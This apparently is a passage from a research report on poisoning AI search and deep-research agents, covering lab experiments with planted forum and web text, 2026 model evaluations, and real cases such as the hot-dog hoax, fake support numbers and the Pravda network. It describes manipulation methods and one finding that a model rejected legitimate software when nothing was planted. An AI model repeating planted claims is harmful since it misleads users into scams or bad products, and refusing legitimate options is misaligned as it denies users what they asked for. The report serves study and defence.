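| Co-STORM | Whole section | 66.7% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| STORM | One | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | Three | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| STORM | Whole section | 90.3% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
| OmniThink | One | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | Three | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| OmniThink | Whole section | 86.4% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

For Co-STORM with one altered page, the calculation is

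0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307

so just under a third of all reports mentioned the fictional item. Zhang and colleagues conclude that exposure is the bottleneck. That is true of citations in Co-STORM, which cited the altered page every time it retrieved it. It is not true of mentions. In every row of the table, influence is the smaller of the two factors. If Google had returned the page every time, Co-STORM's mention rate would have risen to 50.6%, but if the agent had adopted the claim every time it saw it, the rate would have risen to 60.6%.

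For OmniThink (last row), altering a whole section instead of one page raised exposure from 57.4% to 86.4% but lowered influence from 37.8% to 23.1%, and slightly fewer reports mentioned the item.

With one altered page, 22–37% of all reports mentioned the item. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, stating that the agents retrieved the planted text in 57–76% of runs and cited it in 38–51% of reports. The second range comes from the influence column, which covers only runs in which the agent had retrieved the text. The paper's introduction states this condition correctly, but press accounts that rely on the abstract can easily omit it and make the attack sound more reliable than it was.

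### Full threads instead of snippets

Reddit blocks the simple page requests that these agents make, so they normally see only its snippets. Commercial systems may have better access. To imitate them, Zhang and colleagues fetched full threads from a Reddit archive and added a passage of about 130 words to the end of three pages per topic. They chose the end because it is the worst position for an attacker, who could use fake upvotes to move a comment up.

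The planted item appeared in 18.8% of all Co-STORM reports, 30.7% of all STORM reports and 18.3% of all OmniThink reports. Influence, already given as 30 to 53%, was 52.5% for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink. The abstract attributes this range, too, to citations and to an attack on an entire subreddit.

The researchers compare these rates with those for a single altered snippet and find only a modest decline in two agents and none in Co-STORM. Against three altered snippets, which is a fairer comparison, influence was 9 to 12 percentage points lower in all three agents. Surrounding text therefore weakens a planted passage, though not by much given how small a share of the text the passage was. Exposure also fell, most of all for Co-STORM, from 66.1% to 35.7%. The archive covers only Reddit, so target pages on other sites may have dropped out.

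### What resisted

On some topics, the agents rarely or never retrieved pages where an attacker could plant text. No agent retrieved a target page for the questions about weight-loss supplements. For muscle-building supplements, only OmniThink did, and it didn't mention the planted product. The researchers suggest that health authorities and similar sites fill the search results for weight loss. When an agent retrieved no target page, the experiment could not test whether it would have repeated the planted claim.

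On the cryptocurrency questions, the agents retrieved the planted text but usually did not adopt it. Influence was 30% in Co-STORM, 22% in OmniThink and zero in STORM. For a fictional alternative to the American roadside assistance club AAA, it was 67%, 45% and 100% respectively. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a local towing service blends into a discussion of alternatives, while an unknown coin triggers something like scepticism in the model. The coin's name, BananaCoin, may also have reduced its influence. With only one invented item per topic, the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the name.

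OmniThink was the most resistant agent overall, apparently because of how it selects text. It splits the retrieved material into chunks of about 1,000 characters and, for each section of the report, keeps the three whose embeddings are closest to the section's subject. STORM and Co-STORM instead shorten their material by length. OmniThink's selection step favours text that closely matches the subject and was not designed as a defence, so an attacker who tailored text to the subject might do better.

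The length of the planted sentence also mattered, at least for questions about cancelling Comcast. With about eight words, influence was between 15% and 43%. With about 21 words, it was 100% in Co-STORM, 89% in STORM and 50% in OmniThink. A 131-word passage did no better in OmniThink.

Results for single topics should be read with caution because most topics had only 11 questions. In the main experiment, a 13-word sentence about cancelling Comcast had an influence of 41% in Co-STORM. In the test of different lengths, a sentence of the same length on the same topic had an influence of 72%. OmniThink had retrieved one video for all 11 questions about vacuum cleaners but never retrieved the target page in the attack runs, so high recurrence in one week doesn't guarantee exposure in the next. The search results may have changed between the two sets of runs, or GEOSTORM may have failed to recognise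 the page's address.

### 460 questions about supplements

After moderators of a supplements forum reported real attempts at this kind of manipulation, Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test on supplements. They collected posts from subreddits such as r/Peptides and r/biohacking by people deciding whether to take something, and kept those about compounds with little or no good evidence for them. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the posts as 460 questions for a research agent. The planted snippets promoted a compound that doesn't exist. One was written as if by a disappointed user who had switched to it and felt better.

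The researchers used Co-STORM, which retrieved the planted text in 99 of the 460 runs. It mentioned the fictional compound in 46 of those 99 reports:

99/460 × 46/99 = 0.215 × 0.465 = 0.10

Co-STORM mentioned a planted item 30.7% of the time in the main experiment, about three times as often as with the supplement questions. Almost all of the difference comes from exposure, which was 60.6% in the main experiment and 21.5% with the supplement questions, while influence was nearly the same. If the supplement questions had led to a target page as often as the original ones, the mention rate would have been about 28%. The supplement questions were more varied, so no single page could cover many of them.

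A rate of 10% still matters for substances that people inject or swallow. However, it counts any mention of the fake compound, while the paper's introduction describes it as the rate at which the agent recommended the compound. In the published example, the report states that some users had switched to the compound for better results. A reader might well take this as advice, but it is weaker than a recommendation. The questions also came from Reddit posts, which probably made Reddit threads a closer match than they would be for questions from the general public.

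The result seems surprising because the supplement topics in the main experiment had almost no exposure. The difference is probably due to the many reliable sites that cover weight loss in general, whereas an obscure peptide is close to a data void, with few reliable sources.

### What the commercial agents cite

Zhang and colleagues also gave the 176 questions to OpenAI's and Google's research agents, but could only observe them. Both companies run the search on their own servers, where GEOSTORM can't intercept it, and the researchers considered it unethical to post false text on the live web. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point about these two products. It also mentions earlier work in which forum posts led commercial agents to malicious websites.

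User-generated content made up 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations (12.1%), but only three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 (0.4%). Gemini cited each of 102 user-generated pages for at least two questions on the same topic, and it cited one YouTube video about cancelling Comcast in 19 reports.

Gemini's citations show that it reads pages where an attacker could write, but they don't establish whether it would repeat the attacker's text. OpenAI's low figure could mean that its agent rarely retrieves such pages, retrieves them but discards them, or uses them without citing them. Only the first two would protect users. If OpenAI excludes these sites, it has adopted one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested. The researchers used the o4-mini version of OpenAI's agent and a Gemini preview from December 2025, and both companies may have changed their agents since.

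### Tests on newer models

All three open agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write their reports. Exposure depends mainly on the search engine and the queries, so the exposure figures may hold up reasonably well with a better model, but the influence figures might not. Several studies from 2026 have tested newer models, though none relied on a search engine to find the planted pages.

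In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models real Google results, but replaced the first result, or the first three, with planted ones. The 44 questions asked for products or services in health, finance, law and consumer technology. A second model judged whether each answer recommended the attacker's choice, which is a stricter test than checking whether the answer named it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended it in 264 attacks, while GPT-5.4 mini did in 0.8% of attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 21.2% and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. A model's size evidently mattered less than who had trained it.

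Hidden instructions had worked very well on Copilot in 2024, but now they succeeded only 0.3% of the time on average. False evidence was much more effective. A single page from an invented institution succeeded 14.2% of the time, and three pages that seemed to agree independently succeeded 24.8%. The most effective attack, at 37.2%, combined an official-looking page, a review that cited it, and a forum post that cited both. Adding different sources raised the success rate, but repeating one source did not. Developers seem to have had more success training their models to ignore instructions in web pages than training them to judge which pages are reliable.

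Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score may come with a tendency to reject legitimate software. In a side test, the recommendation was an add-on that the user would install for an AI agent. Claude advised against OpenClaw, which is real software, in eight of ten cases in which Chen, Ren and colleagues had planted nothing. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases.

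Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, got much worse results from even newer models. They built a private collection of 72,039 real web pages, added 770 pages promoting invented brands, and let ten agents search it for shopping advice. They counted how often an agent endorsed an invented brand after seeing it. When the planted pages only asserted that the product was good, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed it in 29.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 33.3%. When the pages added ratings, certificates and test reports, those figures rose to 51.6% and 46.8%. Across all ten agents and three styles of page, the rates ranged from 27% to 69%.

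These rates are close to the influence that Zhang and colleagues measured in GPT-4o-mini, so models have not obviously become harder to fool about unknown products in the past two years. The contrast with Claude Sonnet 4.6's zero is harder to interpret because Bi and colleagues counted weak endorsements such as "worth considering", used about five planted pages for every invented brand, and asked about shopping, where a model may be less careful than with medicine or law. A model that resists in one of these tests may therefore fail in another.

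Turning on reasoning lowered the endorsement rate in both models for which the researchers could switch it on and off, from 47.8% to 38.1% in Kimi K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% in the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. This counts against the suggestion from the InceptionRAG experiments that better reasoning makes models more vulnerable, although those attacks used a claim that the model had to piece together itself.

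An attacker can also tune a page to a particular model. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) describes a program that edits a page, checks where the model ranks it, and tries again. In one case, a tourism business that Claude Sonnet 5 had not ranked reached first place within nine rounds of changes to its own website. Edits tuned on the smaller Claude Haiku succeeded at least 92% of the time on Haiku but only about 20% of the time on Sonnet 5. Edits tuned on Sonnet 5 succeeded on that model 47% of the time for one question and 83% for another. The tests used stored copies of web pages, so they don't show whether a search engine would return the edited page.

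Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the live web in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*. They published pages for 80 fictional brands on a public website. Each brand had six versions of a product with the same specifications, almost the same price, and different descriptions and reviews. One version was the original, and the other five were each produced with a different GEO method. They gave the page addresses to ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 Thinking and Grok, and asked each to rank the six versions. By chance, each version would come first 17% of the time. CORE, a method that rewrites text according to the rankings it receives, came first 76.3% of the time in ChatGPT, 67.5% in Grok and 66.3% in Gemini.

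This is a far larger effect than Puerto and colleagues found for general advice such as adding statistics, but CORE didn't work on every model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which read the same texts without web access, usually ranked CORE's version last. In ChatGPT, CORE's success rate also depended on the order of the addresses, rising from 73.8% in one order to 93.8% in reverse. The six candidates were nearly identical products, so the models had little besides the writing to rank them by. A real page has to appear in the search results first, a step that Kong and colleagues skipped by supplying the addresses, and then compete with better-known brands.

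With research agents, the two factors can affect each other within a single run. An agent that reads a planted page early may change its plan and search for more on the same subject. *FORGE* (2026) reports that one such document can redirect the later research and bring more planted pages into the report. An attacker might then need good exposure for only the first page, because the agent's follow-up searches could lead it to the rest.

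## Documented cases of manipulated answers

Most of the evidence of manipulated answers outside the laboratory comes from journalists, security companies and victims. In a demonstration, someone plants text to test a system and then discloses the test. A case is confirmed abuse if there is evidence that someone planted false text to deceive people and that an AI system repeated it, and suspected abuse if the text's purpose or its effect on an answer is unproven.

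### The hot-dog champion

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, created the hot-dog hoax that Schneier wrote about as a demonstration. In February 2026 he spent about 20 minutes writing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website, which gets little traffic. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the article credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at an invented contest in South Dakota. He ranked himself first, as companies do in their own rankings, and gave the other places to invented reporters and real ones who had given permission.

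Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gemini copied the page almost word for word, both in its own app and in AI Overviews. Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat the claim. Gizmodo suggests that Claude was either more discerning or slower to pick up the page. Claude's answer alone can't settle whether the page failed to influence it or had not yet reached it.

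This was an easy case because the subject was a data void. Gizmodo notes that Google's chart of search interest in the topic is a flat line, and presumably no earlier page had ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. The models also had no training data against which to check Germain's page. The hoax is therefore weak evidence that a new page could manipulate answers to a question such as which antivirus program to buy, where it would have to compete with hundreds of others.

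The answers changed after the press covered the hoax. When Gizmodo asked Google which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the overview's answer was that no prominent ones were known for it. After further prompting, the overview mentioned a misinformation case but didn't name Germain or link to his article. ChatGPT first generated a list of hypothetical champions, with the journalist Kara Swisher at the top. When asked for real information, it named Germain, attributed his title to "a single misleading or humorous source", and linked to his article and several follow-ups.

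Gizmodo took this to mean that the companies had noticed the trick. They may have, but the coverage alone could have changed the answers, because searches on the subject now returned pages that called the story a hoax. ChatGPT linked to the follow-ups, which fits this explanation. The Donut's newsletter item *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reported on 24 February that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. It is unclear how long the hoax lasted, because the two outlets may have asked on different days or in different words, and nobody seems to have published a daily record of the answers.

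Germain had planted a second hoax, about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, and it was still working when Scientific American interviewed him for the Science Quickly episode *A tech journalist, some hot dogs and an AI hoax*, released on 4 March 2026. The interviewer searched for the subject during the recording, and the overview described a sergeant in Portland who directed traffic with hoops. Any correction to the hot-dog answers had evidently not fixed the general weakness.

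According to Germain, Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried and failed to take the title from him. She published an article that put her first in a later contest in Paris, but the AI still named Germain as champion. He couldn't remember whether she had asked Google or ChatGPT. He thinks his page won because his BBC article and a few blog posts had repeated its claims, although the BBC article called them false. If so, the reporting that exposed the hoax also protected it from a rival claim, much as Business Insider's article on the glue answer had kept the glue advice in circulation. Unlike Germain's original page, hers had to compete with existing pages on the subject. The search engine may have ranked it too low for the model to read, or the model may have read both pages and repeated the claim that appeared more often.

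### Other tests on live products

The Guardian carried out an earlier demonstration in December 2024, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT's web search. heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search* describes a fake website that looked like a page of product reviews. When asked about a camera reviewed there, ChatGPT gave answers that matched the fake reviews. When the page also contained a hidden instruction to rate the camera favourably, ChatGPT did so even though the reviews were negative. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions* reports that hidden text containing only claims, with no instructions, also influenced the answers.

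A test that manipulated ChatGPT search came after Nestaas and colleagues had steered Copilot and Perplexity earlier the same year, although Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation* called it the first proof of such manipulation on a live AI search tool. The test's findings on hidden instructions are now mainly of historical interest, because such instructions hardly ever worked in the 2026 experiments by Chen, Ren and colleagues.

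In the spring of 2026, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai tested more products by posting false text on the live web, which Zhang and colleagues had ruled out on ethical grounds. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* describes the work. The researchers first put 120 questions to ten AI search tools to see which sites each cited. Four of the tools search mainly the English-language web, and the other six, including Doubao and DeepSeek, search mainly the Chinese-language web. Between six and ten of each tool's ten most-cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users. For each tool, the researchers picked the most-cited site where a new account could post, which gave them nine sites, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu.

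In one experiment, researchers invented a concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", and checked that none of ten AI tools already gave informative answers about it. They then posted articles about the concept containing made-up names and numbers that would be easy to recognise in an answer. They asked each tool the same five questions every day for a week. Eight of the ten tools cited the posts, including all four English-language ones.

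| Tool | Answers that linked to a planted post | Answers that contained a planted detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30 of 32 | 53% |
| Google AI | 15 of 33 | 6% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 35 | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 7 of 20 | 10% |

Each tool's count begins on the day it first cited a post, so the counts overstate the average for a tool that took longer to find one. At five questions a day, ChatGPT's 20 answers cover only four days. The researchers didn't specify which Google product they tested, so the figures for "Google AI" may not apply to AI Overviews.

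Perplexity linked to the posts in more than a third of its answers without repeating any planted details. Judged by citations alone, it would have looked about as vulnerable as ChatGPT. But an answer can treat an invented concept as real without repeating the made-up names or numbers, so the share of misleading answers may be higher than the last column suggests.

The researchers had less success with articles on whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years and on a keyboard that doesn't exist. Of the four English-language tools, only Perplexity cited the posts about programmers, in 11.4% of its answers, and none cited those about the keyboard. Competition from existing pages may explain the difference, since the web is full of opinions on programming jobs and reviews of real keyboards. However, the subject and the type of question also changed, so the experiment can't separate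 these causes. Given the keyboard result, the hot-dog hoax may be a poor guide to product marketing.

Four of the six Chinese tools cited the Cactus Gravity Protocol. In a follow-up, the group invented ten more topics and published one post on each at Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. For nine of the ten topics, at least one of the ten tools cited a post or repeated a planted detail. A Chinese company with a newly coined product term could use the same method at almost no cost. The experiment demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how many companies use it.

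### Health products, retirement savings and supplements

Germain says he wrote about hot dogs to draw attention to commercial manipulation that he considers serious. Gizmodo repeats several of his examples. A brand of cannabis gummies got AI answers to falsely describe its products as "free from side effects". Answers about the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and the best gold IRA companies, which sell American retirement accounts invested in gold, drew directly on press releases promoting companies that ranked highly in the results. Germain also told Scientific American about reviews of a medical product that relied on a fake study a company had posted online.

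Both cases are suspected abuse. In each, promotional material reached an answer, and the claim about the gummies was false. But companies wrote press releases and exaggerated the safety of their products long before AI search existed. Confirming retrieval poisoning would require evidence that the publisher wrote the text at least partly for the model, such as a marketing agency's contract or instructions to its writers. Neither account identifies a customer who was harmed. The potential harm is still much greater than with hot dogs, because someone who trusts such an answer may take an unsuitable product or move their savings.

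The moderators' reports that prompted Zhang and colleagues' supplement test describe another suspected case. Moderators can see suspicious posts and the accounts behind them, but only the person who asked for an AI answer can see it. Their reports are therefore good evidence that people are trying to manipulate answers, but weaker evidence that anyone succeeds. The supplement test doesn't establish whether real attempts succeed, because its simulation left out moderation.

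According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, a grey market in this kind of manipulation has begun to form. Moderators who delete crude advertisements may miss better-written ones from accounts with normal histories, so the forums' reports probably cover the least skilful attempts.

### False customer-service numbers

The best-documented confirmed abuse involves phone numbers. In August 2025, The Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* reported on Alex Rivlin, a Las Vegas real estate company owner who needed to book a shuttle to a cruise ship in Venice. He couldn't find a number in Royal Caribbean's app, so he searched Google for "royal caribbean customer service phone number 24 hours usa" (query from Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*) and called the number highlighted in the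 AI Overview.

The person who answered knew the shuttles' price and pick-up points, offered to waive the shuttle fees, and persuaded Rivlin to pay $768. The next day he found two bogus charges on his credit card. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed. AI Incident Database's *Google AI Overviews and ChatGPT Reportedly Cited Fraudulent Cruise Hotline* gives $768 as the total of the fraudulent charges, but the Post reports it as the amount he agreed to pay on the phone.

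Rivlin's word is the only evidence that he got the number from an overview. However, the Post's reporter and Mike Blumenthal, a consumer search analyst, found Google and ChatGPT giving the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. The same number can't be the official one for several competing companies. OpenAI told the Post that many of the pages ChatGPT had referenced seemed to be gone, and that its answers can take time to update after abusive content is removed. Google said it had acted on several of the examples. In these replies, neither company said how long the number had been circulating or how many people had called it.

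Scammers post a false telephone number on review sites and message boards as the contact for a well-known company. If enough pages repeat it, a search engine may treat the repetition as a sign that the number is correct. A language model may reject a wildly wrong drug dose, but it has little basis for rejecting a false telephone number, which looks as plausible as a real one. Callers then reach someone who confidently poses as an employee, which seems to confirm the answer.

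Some companies have no phone line, which creates a data void. Android Central describes an Indian customer who looked for the number of Swiggy Instamart, a grocery delivery service, and reached someone who asked him to share his screen and accept a payment request. Swiggy Instamart offers support only by chat, so no legitimate page could have listed a number to compete with the scammer's. This account comes from a Reddit post and has less independent support than Rivlin's.

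Security companies have found organised campaigns of the same kind. For *Engine Fault* (Woodard, 2025), the security firm Cyjax traced more than 150 fake support pages impersonating 14 airlines, including KLM, Delta and Lufthansa. Aurascape, which sells security for AI systems, found that scammers had got their phone numbers into Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, according to Gizmodo's account of the company's technical report. Both firms profit from concern about such attacks, but their findings fit what the Post's reporter found in Google and ChatGPT.

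The fake customer service number scam is older than AI Overviews. In August 2024, Ovide reported in *Don't trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam* that apparent impostors of Delta and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase appeared in the "People also ask" section of Google's ordinary results. Search specialists had got Google to highlight a bogus business number in about 22 minutes. AI answers therefore gave scammers another outlet for pages they were already producing. No public figures show whether people are more likely to call a number in an overview than one in a list of results.

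Wrong phone numbers in AI answers aren't always planted. The marketing agency Seer Interactive asked seven AI search systems 178 questions about companies' phone numbers and reported the results in *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*. Some of the wrong numbers may have been out of date or made up by the model. The agency didn't show that scammers controlled them, so the 36% is not an estimate of how common the scam is.

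### The Pravda network

Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites, is the best-known suspected case with a political aim. It spreads pro-Kremlin claims through about 150 domains that appear independent. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

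NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading AI tools on false claims from the network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the tools repeated the claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 33.5% of answers repeated a false claim, 48.2% identified it as disinformation, and 18.2% were inconclusive. Seven of the ten tools cited the network's articles, according to The Daily Declaration (2025). Some of those citations appeared in answers that debunked the claim.

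Accounts of the audit disagree on how the claims reached the models. Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network is infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", whereas Meduza (2025) describes the same audit as evidence that the articles had entered the training data. Retrieval is the simpler explanation when a chatbot linked to one of the articles. Without a link, the claim could have come from training, an uncited page, or another website with the same story. Removing the network's pages from search results would help only with claims that chatbots retrieve.

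The network's purpose is also uncertain. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text to influence language models attribute only a "potential intent" to the network, while NewsGuard is more definite. Publishing millions of articles could also help the network reach human readers or rank higher in ordinary search, and the output alone can't show which aim came first.

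Data voids could explain much of the 33% even if the network has no special ability to influence AI. The audit tested stories that the network had spread. News organisations ignore many invented stories, so someone who searches for the details of one may find mostly the sites that promote it. The percentage then applies to people who already know the story and ask about it. It doesn't measure how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda in answers to general questions about the war in Ukraine. Both explanations can be true, since a propagandist can create a story that nobody else covers and then fill the search results with copies of it.

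NewsGuard had obtained a similar figure in 2024 with stories from another Russian operation, run by John Mark Dougan. His 167 websites included fake local newspapers such as the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post". The excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre breaks down 570 answers from ten chatbots about 19 false stories. Of these, 152 repeated the falsehood outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer:

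(152 + 29) / 570 = 31.75%

Another 245 answers debunked the story, and 144 were refusals. The sites' names may have helped, since the models Schuster and colleagues tested favoured fictional newspapers over individuals. The two audits used different stories, so the rise from 31.75% to about 33% isn't evidence of a trend.

### Errors without an attacker

AI search also spreads false claims that nobody planted. Lily Ray, the search specialist whose tip led to Germain's hoax, describes an example in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026). When she asked Perplexity for recent news about her field, it described a September 2025 "Perspective" update to Google's ranking system that never happened. Its only two sources were marketing agency blog posts that she judged to be AI-generated. Months later, ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews were still explaining what the update had changed.

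Ray theorizes that one program invents a detail, automated websites copy it, and AI search then mistakes the copies for agreement among sources. She has not traced each step, but the theory is plausible given how models treated copied reports in the experiments by Metales and colleagues. The blogs' owners presumably wanted visitors and were not trying to make people believe in this particular update. The case therefore falls outside the definition of poisoning, although the reader gets the same kind of false answer.

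The wording of a question can also steer the answer. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, written for the Australian research centre ADM+S, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam compared overviews about two conspiracy theories. The chemtrails theory holds that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to modify the weather or climate. The other theory holds that "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea, are a plot to monitor and control residents. For a week in January 2026, they collected overviews and first-page results for neutral searches and for searches worded as a believer might put them, such as "15 minute city segregation".

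Most of the overviews for believers' searches rejected the theory, often by calling it misinformation without explaining why. However, 12.5% of those on 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The researchers' example is an answer to "15 minute cities versus smart cities control", which said that critics focus on control, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". Reasonable people could disagree with that classification, because surveillance by city authorities is a legitimate concern even if the supposed plot is not. The percentage depends partly on how strictly the researchers judged such wording.

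Overviews handled chemtrails better. Kasianenko and colleagues conclude that Google is capable of stronger safeguards and should extend them to newer theories. They may be right, since Google demoted chemtrail results after criticism in 2015. But people have been debunking chemtrails since the 1990s, so even a system with no special safeguard would find more good pages about them than about a newer theory. A shortage of good pages would also help explain why chatbots do badly on fresh stories from the Pravda network.

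Google told The Conversation, which first published the researchers' article, that overviews, like traditional search, are meant to match web content to the words in a query. If so, a loaded question can bring one-sided sources into the model's context. The ordinary search results also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the theories. Before blaming an attacker for a bad answer, an investigator therefore has to check whether a neutral question produces it too.

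### Why nobody outside the companies can count the cases

No public figure exists for the share of AI answers that have been manipulated. In the largest independent audit of AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims against the cited pages. About 11% were unsupported or contradicted by those pages, according to the researchers' university (WashU, 2026). A successfully poisoned answer would usually pass this test, because the planted claim does appear on the cited page. Germain's hot-dog ranking, for example, would have counted as supported.

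Checking the claims against reality would be harder, and even a large sample could miss a rare problem. Suppose that one overview in 10,000 is poisoned. A sample of 7,583 overviews, the number that Xu and colleagues collected, would contain 0.76 poisoned ones on average, and the chance of finding none would be

(1 − 1/10,000)^7,583 = 0.47

If one overview in 10,000 were poisoned, a sample like the audit's would contain no case nearly half the time. But the same rate would mean 250,000 or more poisoned overviews a month, because overviews have over 2.5 billion monthly users, who each see at least one. The results also depend on which questions are sampled, since overviews appeared for 46.1% of the hobby and leisure searches in the audit but only 7.5% of the political ones.

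Outsiders don't know what people ask, which passages the model receives, or what each user sees in reply. Website owners have no dashboard that shows whether their pages appeared in an AI answer, as Search Engine Journal points out. The search companies have most of these records. They could, for example, count how many answers used a page before they removed it as spam, but none appears to have published such a figure. Even these companies would often have to guess who wrote a forum comment and why.

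The known cases don't show how common manipulated answers are, because others may go unnoticed. Germain announced his own hoax, and Rivlin noticed strange charges on his card. Someone who buys a mediocre supplement because of a planted comment has no such warning and probably never learns that the recommendation came from the seller.

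## Companies that rank themselves first

A self-ranking list is a "best of" page on which the publisher puts itself or its own product first. Germain used this format for his hot-dog hoax, but most of these lists cover real products and make few provably false claims. This makes them hard to classify as either optimisation or manipulation. A company may praise what it sells, and "best" is an opinion, but someone who asks a search engine for the best accounting software doesn't expect the answer to come from a firm that sells it.

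### From a company blog to an AI answer

A software company might publish "The 10 Best Accounting Tools of 2026" on its blog, with its own product at the top and nine rivals below. The title closely matches what buyers type, so the page has a good chance of ranking for "best" queries. The year also helps, because Google favours recent pages for such queries and ChatGPT adds "2026" to some of its fan-out searches, as Ray observes in *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?* The model then finds a ready-made list of recommendations. In one of Ray's examples, an AI Overview on the best content marketing agencies recommended agencies that had ranked themselves first on the pages it cited.

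These pages had little competition at first. Ray's *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* argues that most companies used to be uncomfortable showing such biased content to human readers. Ray dated 184 self-ranking pages from 146 brands by the month each first drew visitors from search, and found a surge in 2025. By the end of that year they were common in the software industry. Allsopp's *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (2025) found one on 169 of 250 Google results pages for "best software" queries, or 67.6%.

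Allsopp works for Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. He also checked where recommended brands ranked in 750 "best" lists that ChatGPT had used as sources. They tended to rank near the top, even after he adjusted for list length. The model may be following the order of the lists, but a popular product would also rank high on many lists and get recommended for other reasons.

### Sales pitch or sham comparison

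Google tells website owners to ask whether their pages offer original research, avoid exaggerated titles, and give people a reason to trust them. Ray starts her case against the lists with these questions and answers no to each. The publishers rarely show any sign of having tried the competing products, "best" implies an independent evaluation, and the publishers are ranking their own products. One company in her sample had published 340 of these lists. The pages seem to be meant for machines, since a human reader would have no use for that many lists with the same winner.

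Grow and Convert, an agency that writes product lists for its clients, replies that people who search for business software expect a sales pitch and can see whose website they are on. Its example is an article on trucking software that it wrote for a client called Toro. The article discusses Toro's product first and explains what companies that haul bulk goods need, but it doesn't rank the products or claim to have tested the others. The agency agrees with Ray that a company misleads people if it pretends to have compared all the options objectively and found itself the best. They disagree mostly about how Google treats these pages.

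The reply works for people who read the page, but less well for those who read an overview based on it, because few of them will open the page. Ray cites a 2025 Pew Research study in which users clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits. A defender could blame the search company, since the publisher wrote an advertisement under its own name and the model turned it into neutral advice. That is a fair defence of the Toro article, but it is harder to accept from a company that hides its interest even on its own site. Allsopp found that almost every company promoting itself writes about itself in the third person.

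One test is whether the main claim would still be fair if a model repeated it without the publisher's name. A buyer can check the claim "This program is designed for bulk haulage," and it matters little who wrote it, so it would pass. "This is the best program of 2026" would fail because its value depends entirely on who did the judging.

Google's wording doesn't settle the matter. Its questions about content describe quality, and its spam policy, which has explicitly covered AI answers since May 2026, depends on the publisher's purpose, which outsiders can only infer. American consumer law comes closer to a usable test. According to Search Engine Land, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bars companies from presenting content they control as independent reviews and from publishing reviews of products that nobody used. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. Ray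 drew attention to the rule with a reference table she generated with Claude's help, but the table is not a legal opinion. A company could argue that a page on its own blog, under its own logo, isn't presented as independent.

### Bought and exchanged recommendations

A company that pays for a place on someone else's list can't give that answer. The growth adviser Kevin Indig notes in his newsletter, Growth Memo, that money can sometimes influence supposedly objective lists, and that Google can't detect private deals. Readers of the page or the overview can't see who paid either.

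Companies also agree to include each other in their lists, so that each is recommended on a website other than its own. Ray compares this to the old practice of trading reciprocal links. A model that counts mentions counts the two pages as separate sources that agree, although neither company would have listed the other without the arrangement. As with copied pages, the sources are not independent, but this is harder to detect because the two pages need not share any sentences.

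A paid video reviewer may disclose the payment in an on-screen label, as the rules require, but a search system that works from the transcript may never receive it. Ray lists YouTube among the sites that AI Overviews cite most for "best" queries, so these missing disclosures could affect many answers.

The self-ranking list is the most honest of these methods in terms of what a reader can discover. It is also the easiest to detect, since a program only has to compare the website's name with the first name on the list.

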